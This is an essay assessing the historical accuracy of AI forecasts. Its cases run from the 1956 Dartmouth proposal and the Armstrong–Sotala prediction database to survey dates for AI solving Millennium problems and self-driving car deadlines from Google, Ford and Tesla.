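# Are AI forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic? The record from Dartmouth to recent benchmarks

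## The 1956 Dartmouth project and the planning fallacy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people need intelligence for, such as proving theorems, playing chess or holding a conversation. Its founders began forecasting its progress in the 1950s, and researchers, company heads and journalists have continued since. Many of the dates they predicted have passed, so anyone can check whether the forecasts were too early or too late. People commonly assume they were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had encountered the view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and that we should therefore discount current projections.

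"Optimistic" is ambiguous here because it can mean expecting an ability soon or expecting it to do good. A researcher who thinks machines will overtake people within ten years, and dreads it, is an optimist in the first sense and a pessimist in the second. "Too early" and "too late" are clearer. A forecast is too early if the ability came after the forecast date, and too late if it came before.

The size of a forecast's error matters as well as its direction. One measure is the time an event actually took divided by the time the forecaster predicted. In 1871 British Columbia agreed to join Canada on condition that a railway reach the west coast within ten years. It took fourteen, so the ratio is 1.4. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early. If the railway had taken five years, the ratio would have been 0.5 and the forecast too late. For an event that still hasn't happened, we can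 calculate only a minimum ratio, which rises every year.

### Planners and observers

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) opens its account of why people misjudge their own work with several late construction projects, including the railway. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late.

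Kahneman and Tversky explained the planning fallacy by the kind of information people use. The inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, such as the steps, the people and the foreseeable snags. The outside view is a forecast based on how long similar past cases took, and those cases are called the reference class. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by PMI, the professional body for project managers, describes a procedure that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. The planner collects a reference class, works out the distribution of its results, and compares the present project with that distribution.

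People seldom do this unprompted. Buehler and colleagues suggested that making a prediction focuses people on the future rather than the past, that past cases often look too different to compare, and that people attribute past delays to causes that will not recur. Their example is an academic who takes home a briefcase full of work every Friday, never finishes it, and blames last weekend's failure on a visit from the in-laws.

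To measure the planning fallacy, researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, a date if everything went as well as it could, and a date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the students took an average of 55.5 days, about 1.6 times as long. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

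The last experiment matters most for AI. Forty-one students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. The researchers then gave each student's case to three observers, 123 in all. Every observer saw the deadline and the student's prediction, along with the student's plans, memories of earlier assignments, or both.

| | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Ratio of actual to predicted time |
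|---|---|---|---|
| Students predicting their own work | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Observers predicting the students' work | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The planners' predictions were too early and the observers' were too late. The observers were no more accurate, missing by about 2.7 days on average against the planners' 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past record in their written reasoning, against one planner in 41. That record may have misled them. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the students remembered similar assignments as having taken longer than this one did, and an outside view based on slower tasks gives a date that is too late. In another of the experiments, the researchers made students connect their past delays to the current task. This removed the average bias towards early dates, but it also failed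 to make individual predictions more accurate.

Later writers have credited outsiders with more accuracy than the 1994 experiments showed. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, describes experienced outsiders as often "much more accurate" than planners. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites the experiments for the idea that project managers estimate well as long as they are not directly involved. That may be true of experienced managers, but the observers at Waterloo were undergraduates reading about a stranger, and they did no better than the planners.

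So the case for pushing a forecast later depends on who made it. A laboratory predicting when it will finish its next system is like the thesis students, while an outsider predicting the same date is like the observers, and these experiments give no reason to move the outsider's date later still. The students' tasks also took only days or weeks, and they knew roughly what the work involved, whereas early AI researchers were predicting when they would finish work that nobody had done before.

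### The proposal and the summer

On 31 August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer's work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there. Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from their proposal.

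McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten people. They started from a conjecture, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Seven topics followed:

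- automatic computers
- programming a computer to use a language
- networks of artificial neurons
- a theory of how large a calculation has to be
- self-improvement
- abstractions
- randomness and creativity

Only one sentence in the Dartmouth proposal is a forecast with a date. Its four writers expected "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems" if well-chosen scientists worked on them together for a summer.

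Two popular accounts of the Dartmouth project fit the record poorly. A 2024 University of Sydney article says the scientists were convinced they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer, but the proposal predicted an advance on one problem out of several and gave no date for its conjecture about simulating intelligence. Judith Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine for the seventieth anniversary, says the workshop failed to deliver and research funding dried up. Muehlhauser, however, puts the peak of enthusiasm between 1956 and 1973, with the American defence research agency cutting its AI funding only near the end of that period.

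A remark about hardware gives a better idea of how close the four proposers thought they were to their goal. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". One of those computers was Rochester's 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes.

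The meeting opened on 18 June 1956 and lasted about eight weeks. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy recalled that the foundation gave half the money requested and that the participants, who all had their own research agendas, came at different times and stayed for different periods. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, adds that they did not agree on a general theory of the field, or of learning in particular.

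Participants did present work and start new projects at Dartmouth. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell came for only a few days, but McCarthy called them "the stars of the show". They presented their logic theory machine, a program that found proofs in formal logic, and compared its output with records of students working on the same kind of problem. Alex Bernstein of IBM described a chess program he was building. In response, McCarthy invented alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, but he failed to convince Bernstein of its merits. Minsky had an idea for a program to prove theorems in geometry. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter built the program with McCarthy as a consultant. The shortcomings of the programming language they used led McCarthy to propose a new one, Lisp, in 1958.

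On its own wording, the proposal did not fail, because its forecast was conditional on a group working together for a summer, and no group did. Even without that condition, there is no test for a "significant advance". A generous judge could count the logic theory machine, but Simon and Newell brought that with them, and the geometry program came later. The forecast was too vague to score, so there is no ratio of actual to predicted time for it.

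McCarthy privately hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, by which he meant a machine with general common sense as well as skill at particular tasks. He wrote in 2006 that this hope "was not realized at Dartmouth", and blamed the shortage of money and, chiefly, the participants' separate agendas. But at a conference the same year, according to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, he said the main reason was that "AI is harder than we thought". The first explanation may be about why nobody collaborated, and the second about why collaboration would not have been enough.

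The failure to collaborate is the part of the Dartmouth story that looks most like the planning fallacy, because McCarthy had relevant experience to draw on. In 1952 he and Shannon had invited researchers to write for *Automata Studies*, which appeared only in 1956, and he was disappointed that so few of the papers dealt with making machines behave intelligently. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep the next group to the subject. One earlier project is a small reference class, but it suggested what would happen at Dartmouth, where researchers kept pursuing their own interests.

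### Simon's and Minsky's dates

Clearer forecasts soon followed. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the central passages. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

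Only the chess prediction can be scored cleanly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the talk, for a ratio of 4. The theorem and the music also came decades late, though the exact year depends on how one reads "important" and "considerable". Simon was partly a planner, since he and Newell were building theorem-proving programs themselves, and he openly acknowledged that successful examples were "still very few".

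Simon's best-known line is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The University of Sydney article dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage has people keeping a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough terrain or dealing with others face to face. But people can keep a comparative advantage even where machines are able to do everything, because it depends on which worker is relatively cheaper at a task. The passage therefore doesn't undo Simon's claim about capability, which was far too early. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide up work held up remarkably well.

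In 1961, aged 33, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". No machine had done so when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes it hard to count this as a failed forecast. By 1967 he had dropped the hedge, writing that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997. In 2006 McCarthy wrote that no well accepted plan for reaching human-level AI existed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 1.3 (39 years against 30).

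A third quotation attributed to Minsky should be left out of the record. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey doing things it could not do.

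Some researchers were less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% put adult human-level intelligence in computers more than fifty years away, and 27% put it twenty years away or less. Muehlhauser found that most early publications in the field contain no forecast dates.

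### A sound forecast at the time?

Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what could be known in 1955, and concluded that it was "surprisingly good" and yet "wildly inaccurate". The four men who wrote it had as good a claim as anyone then to be experts on AI. They had built machines or designed computers, they broke the problem into parts, and they knew that trying every possible answer was hopelessly inefficient. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people, and there was no strong reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965, turned out to be closer to the truth, but he had no background in computing, and an observer at the time should have trusted the four men over him.

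The proposal is less clearly inaccurate than that verdict suggests, because McCarthy and his co-authors never wrote that a summer would complete the tasks. Armstrong and colleagues score it on whether machines could do the listed tasks, and in 2014 they found all of them incomplete. Because of language models, that judgement is now out of date on the use of language. The proposal did, however, rest on the mistaken belief that the tasks were of a manageable size.

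Armstrong and colleagues' explanation for that belief complicates the usual advice to take the outside view. They think the four were already taking it implicitly. The four had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models and then into working machines, and intelligence looked like another such problem, so they expected to solve it too. Using their own successes as the reference class made their forecast too early, just as a reference class of slow assignments made the Waterloo observers' forecasts too late. A sceptic in 1955 could have replied that formal methods had so far dealt with the easy problems, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that this was equally plausible. They also distinguish grind, where more labour and money reliably bring the goal closer, from insight, where someone has to have a new idea. They consider grind fairly predictable. Their example of insight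 is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still open when they wrote, and they ask how anyone could have predicted when it would be proved.

Their five case studies cannot establish an error rate, because they chose the predictions for being famous, and a bold forecast that goes badly wrong is more likely to become famous than a cautious one. Estimating that rate requires a wider collection, such as the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had already analysed in *How We're Predicting AI*.

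## Published dates for human-level AI: the Armstrong and Sotala study

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala based their 2012 study on 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a person's. Many predictions about AI have no date. Some are conditional, such as the claim that cheap, easily copied AI would cause mass unemployment, and others are claims that AI is impossible.

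The dates came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction summarised several experts' opinions, he took the median, meaning the middle one.
- If the predictor gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged, because the list held roughly equal numbers of each.

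Some wording still required judgement. A 1990 prediction of AI "within thirty years" is dated 2020 if thirty years is the forecast, but 2005, the midpoint, if thirty years is the end of a range. Armstrong made these judgements alone, and he and Sotala published the data so that readers could make their own.

The resulting dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about how people choose their dates. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The law failed the test, because among the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death.

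The second belief is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, so that their work seems important but they won't be proved wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were spread in much the same way as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failures.

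Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be poor at predicting human-level AI. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task, can break it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI did not yet exist, so people who predicted its date got no such feedback.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, found that the published data had no column separating the two groups. The closest match was "expert authority", one of eight columns that recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date. The others covered methods such as causal models, philosophical arguments and the outside view. The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they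 had made a mistake.

The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who reported the quotation that Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. The data therefore cannot support the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike.

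AI Impacts had already grouped an edited version of the data by the predictors' occupations. Armstrong made a new count using these groups, which separate AI researchers in general from those working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a newer name for AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
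| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups do look different, with AGI researchers expecting human-level AI soonest. One possible reason is the planning fallacy, since they were predicting the result of their own work, like the thesis students at Waterloo. Another is that people who already think AGI is near are more likely to become AGI researchers.

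Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. AI researchers favoured them only weakly, since nearly as many of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The test of the Maes-Garreau law did not use the misread column, so its result still holds. The finding that the predicted dates vary widely also holds.

### Why every failed prediction was too early

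By 2012, fifteen of the 95 predictions had proved too early and none had proved too late. Until human-level AI exists, a dated prediction can be proved wrong only when its date passes, so this record is not strong evidence that people expect AI too soon.

Suppose that in 1980 three people predicted human-level AI for 2000, 2030 and 2080. By 2012 the first prediction had failed and the other two were still open. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, the second will have been ten years too early and the third forty years too late. But anyone counting failures before 2040 would find only forecasts that were too early, even if most people had chosen dates as late as 2080. Nor can anyone refute the claim that AI is impossible until someone builds it.

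The fifteen failed predictions were too early, but they don't show whether the other eighty will prove too early or too late. The resemblance between the failed predictions and the rest also means little, because a prediction from 1990 could be among the fifteen if it allowed twenty years for AI, but not if it allowed fifty.

Who publishes a date also affects the record. Someone who expects human-level AI in twenty years may be more likely to name a year than someone who expects it in two centuries, because the claim is more striking. A survey avoids part of this problem by asking people who would not otherwise have given a date. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, who gave much later dates than Simon or Minsky had. Some respondents put human-level AI more than fifty years away, and nobody could show that those forecasts were too early until after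 2022.

Michie's survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but it is a single entry in the database that Armstrong and Sotala used. Counting each respondent separately would have made the early predictions look far less optimistic. When Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later edited the data, they removed the survey to keep only public statements. They also removed duplicates and some predictions collected in a way that would have picked up only early dates.

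*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are hopeful about AI's potential. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes a 2023 AI Impacts survey that asked researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would do the same for every occupation. The median date for tasks was 2047. The median for occupations was more than 69 years later, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

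If such a small change to a question can move the answer by decades, some of the disagreement among the 95 predictions may come from different definitions of human-level AI. Armstrong's single-year format hides these differences because it records all the predictions as dates for the same event.

### Steady work, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

A forecast of something narrower than human-level AI can be judged too optimistic or too pessimistic once that thing has happened. Famous mathematical problems are useful for this because everyone agrees on what has to be proved. They can also be used to test Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight.

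Their examples of grind were the steady improvement of computer chips and the release dates of video games, which slip but are seldom far off. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved. Because the hypothesis had been open so long, they thought it probably wouldn't be solved soon, but that any forecast would need a wide margin of error.

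Armstrong and Sotala considered human-level AI even harder to predict, because nobody could list the insights it required. Many predictors had simply estimated when computers would match the brain in speed or number of components. This approach assumes that AI needs only more work, not new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala objected that these predictors often gave no argument for that assumption.

By December 2024, researchers were giving dates for AI solving such problems. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem "like a Millennium problem" was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat, the median for "solving long-standing unsolved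 problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem" was 27 years, or about 2050. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

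The next day the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then confirmed that the reasoning is valid.

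The surveyed researchers' median forecast was that AI would take about thirty years to reach the milestone. It took about two, so the forecast was too late by a factor of about fifteen. Simon's chess forecast, by comparison, was too early by a factor of four. A median is only the midpoint of people's expectations, and one event cannot show that their whole range was wrong, but few forecasters thought so early a date was likely. Todd, whose forecasts were bolder than most, had given the milestone a 7% chance by December 2027.

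Because Alpöge contributed to the proof, it is unclear whether AI solved the problem or helped a mathematician solve it. According to the summary of his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he might combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The wording of the survey milestone leaves unclear how much human help is allowed.

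The forecast looks too late even without the Riemann proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd credits that solution to AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

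A different forecast explicitly allowed for human help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. The median forecast therefore reached 50% somewhat before 2040, which was much closer than 2054 but still too late.

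Forecasts for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were also too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

These misses support Armstrong and Sotala's view that it is hard to predict when insights will come. They also show that a problem's age can mislead forecasters. Human mathematicians had failed to settle the hypothesis for over 160 years, but no system like Claude had tried it in that time. That record was a poor reference class for what such a system could do, much as the Dartmouth group's earlier successes were a poor guide to the difficulty of intelligence.

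The proof also blurs the line between grind and insight, because it needed both new ideas and an enormous amount of detailed work. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having novel insights. That expectation made his forecast too late. If a task needs insight, forecasters have good reason to widen their range of dates in both directions, but no reason to move the whole range later.

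### The 2026 panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also forecast when AGI will arrive, but it is too early to score that forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-term questions, gave a median of 2047.

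The definition requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The forecast is for the year in which more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists.

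All these dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so without that condition the chance reaches 50% between those years. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, several months before AI solved its first Millennium problem.

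## Deadlines set by companies: self-driving cars and AI-written code

Most of the deadlines that companies set for self-driving cars have passed, so we can check them, unlike the panel's date for AGI. Like the thesis students at Waterloo, the executives who set these deadlines were usually making predictions about their own projects.

SAE, a society of automotive engineers, grades driving automation in levels. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road. At level 4, it needs no driver but may work only in certain places or weather. At level 5, it can drive anywhere. No company claims to have reached level 5.

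### Six promises

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked a list of executives' predictions about self-driving cars since 2017. The list comes from *Autonomous car forecasts*, a Driverless Future web page that recorded the date and source of each prediction. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) judged that none of the 17 predictions that had fallen due, out of 23, had come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that 18 of 20 had fallen due and that still none had come true.

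The table lists three promises from that web page and three by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Ford's wording comes from its press release, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016).

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Driverless cars on the market | 2018 | Missed. Waymo, which began inside Google, now runs driverless taxis |
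| Andy Palmer, Nissan, August 2013 | Fully autonomous cars for consumers, able to drive in city traffic | 2020 | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" level 4 vehicle in a ride-hailing service, with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed. Ford stopped funding the work in 2022 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
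| Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | None by the end of 2020, about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Musk, January 2025 | "Unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin" | June 2025 | Opened in June with a safety monitor in each car. The first cars without one followed in January 2026 |

Ford had paid a start-up, Argo AI, to develop its system, and Argo closed after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew. Ford explained that it had expected to bring level 4 technology to market by 2021, "but things have changed" (Smart Cities Dive). Jim Farley, by then Ford's chief executive, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" (Fortune, 2022).

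Brooks's verdict that no prediction came true depends on a strict definition of full autonomy. Driverless Future also lists an October 2017 prediction by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. In 2019 Waymo began running taxis in Chandler, Arizona, with no driver in the car. Huang was right if these taxis count as fully autonomous, but Brooks does not count them, because Waymo's staff monitored them remotely and sometimes sent out a driver to take over.

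### How late was Tesla?

In October 2015 Musk said Tesla would have a car capable of full autonomy in about three years. He had given the same estimate in an interview the month before, according to Driverless Future, and had added one to three years for regulatory approval. The ratio of actual to predicted time depends on which later event counts as success.

| What counts as success | Date | Years taken | Ratio |
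|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised software for a small group of testers | October 2020 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Supervised software for every North American buyer | November 2022 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Driverless taxis in Austin | January 2026 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| A car that drives anywhere without supervision | Not by December 2026 | At least 11.2 | At least 3.7 |

Musk said "full autonomy", so Tesla's supervised software should not count as fulfilling his forecast, even though Tesla named it Full Self-Driving. The ratio of actual to predicted time is therefore at least 3.4, about twice the thesis students' 1.6. Google came closer, with a ratio of 2 if a taxi counts as a car on the market. Brin allowed about six years, and Waymo had a driverless service across San Francisco after about twelve.

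### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current versions are.

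The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million miles of driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the gap varied widely between cities, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

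Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred the driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its taxis still run on city streets.

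Tesla runs driverless taxis in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida. It was slow to remove the safety monitors. As late as August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether that figure includes supervised miles, and puts the fleet at just over 1,300 vehicles. That is about 0.13% of the one million that Musk promised for 2020.

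### Why the dates were too early

Musk's forecasts look like a clear case of the planning fallacy. Year after year he named dates a few months or a couple of years away, knowing his earlier forecasts had been wrong. In July 2023, after forecasting that Teslas would drive better than people by the end of that year, he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

But executives also gave dates that were too early for other companies' cars. Driverless Future has several examples. In February 2015 Fields estimated that fully autonomous cars would be on the market within five years, but was reluctant to claim that Ford would have one. Volkswagen's head of digital strategy expected the first ones by 2019 but did not claim they would be Volkswagens. A General Motors executive said most of the industry expected self-driving cars by 2020 or sooner. The planning fallacy cannot explain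 errors about other companies' projects, and the observers at Waterloo erred in the opposite direction. Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute, an outsider to the car industry, was more cautious, saying in 2013 that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to populate American roads.

Nearly everyone in the industry underestimated how hard it would be for a driverless car to handle situations that come up once in thousands of trips. Brooks blames this "long tail of difficult situations" for years of delay. Ford, quoted in The Robot Report, called the broad deployment of level 4 self-driving "perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time".

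Rare situations still cause problems for Waymo. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Brooks, Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked intersections.

Rare situations explain why the cars were late, and the planning fallacy may explain why their makers did not allow for the delay. Musk knew about the difficulty in May 2017, when he said that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be good enough, since nobody would want to fall asleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. In the same answer, he said drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

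Regulation explains less of the delay. Kothari says in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla has grown fastest in Texas and Florida because they have fewer regulatory obstacles, and that its San Francisco taxis still have drivers because of California's rules. But even in those two states, Tesla had no driverless service until January 2026. The date Musk gave in 2015 was also for the technology alone, and he allowed more time for approval.

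Companies can also gain from announcing an early date, whether or not they believe it. According to Brooks, many Tesla buyers paid for its self-driving software because they expected their cars to soon earn money as taxis. Investors sued Tesla in 2023, alleging that Musk's statements about the timeline had misled them. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Musk's pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation, but this is weaker evidence of a motive to announce early dates because he has to get the cars running to meet the target.

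Nobody outside Tesla can tell which dates Musk privately expected, so his record doesn't show whether his forecasts were misjudgement or salesmanship. The distinction matters to anyone trying to correct them. A single multiplier would have corrected the thesis students' dates reasonably well.

No single correction factor works for Musk's forecasts. In April 2019 he expected driverless Tesla taxis in about 15 months, and the first ones took 81, or 5.4 times as long. In January 2025 he expected them in five months, and they took twelve, or 2.4 times as long. If a company says "next year" to sell cars, it may say so whether the product is two years away or ten. In that case, a forecaster would do better to ignore the announced date and look at how far the cars already drive without human help.

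### Did the sceptics do better?

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 to counter what he saw as hype. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He expected driverless taxi services in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and in fifty no earlier than 2028. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and in fifteen by October 2026, so the first forecast was right and the second almost certainly will be. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared the second correct in mid-2026, eighteen months before 2028.

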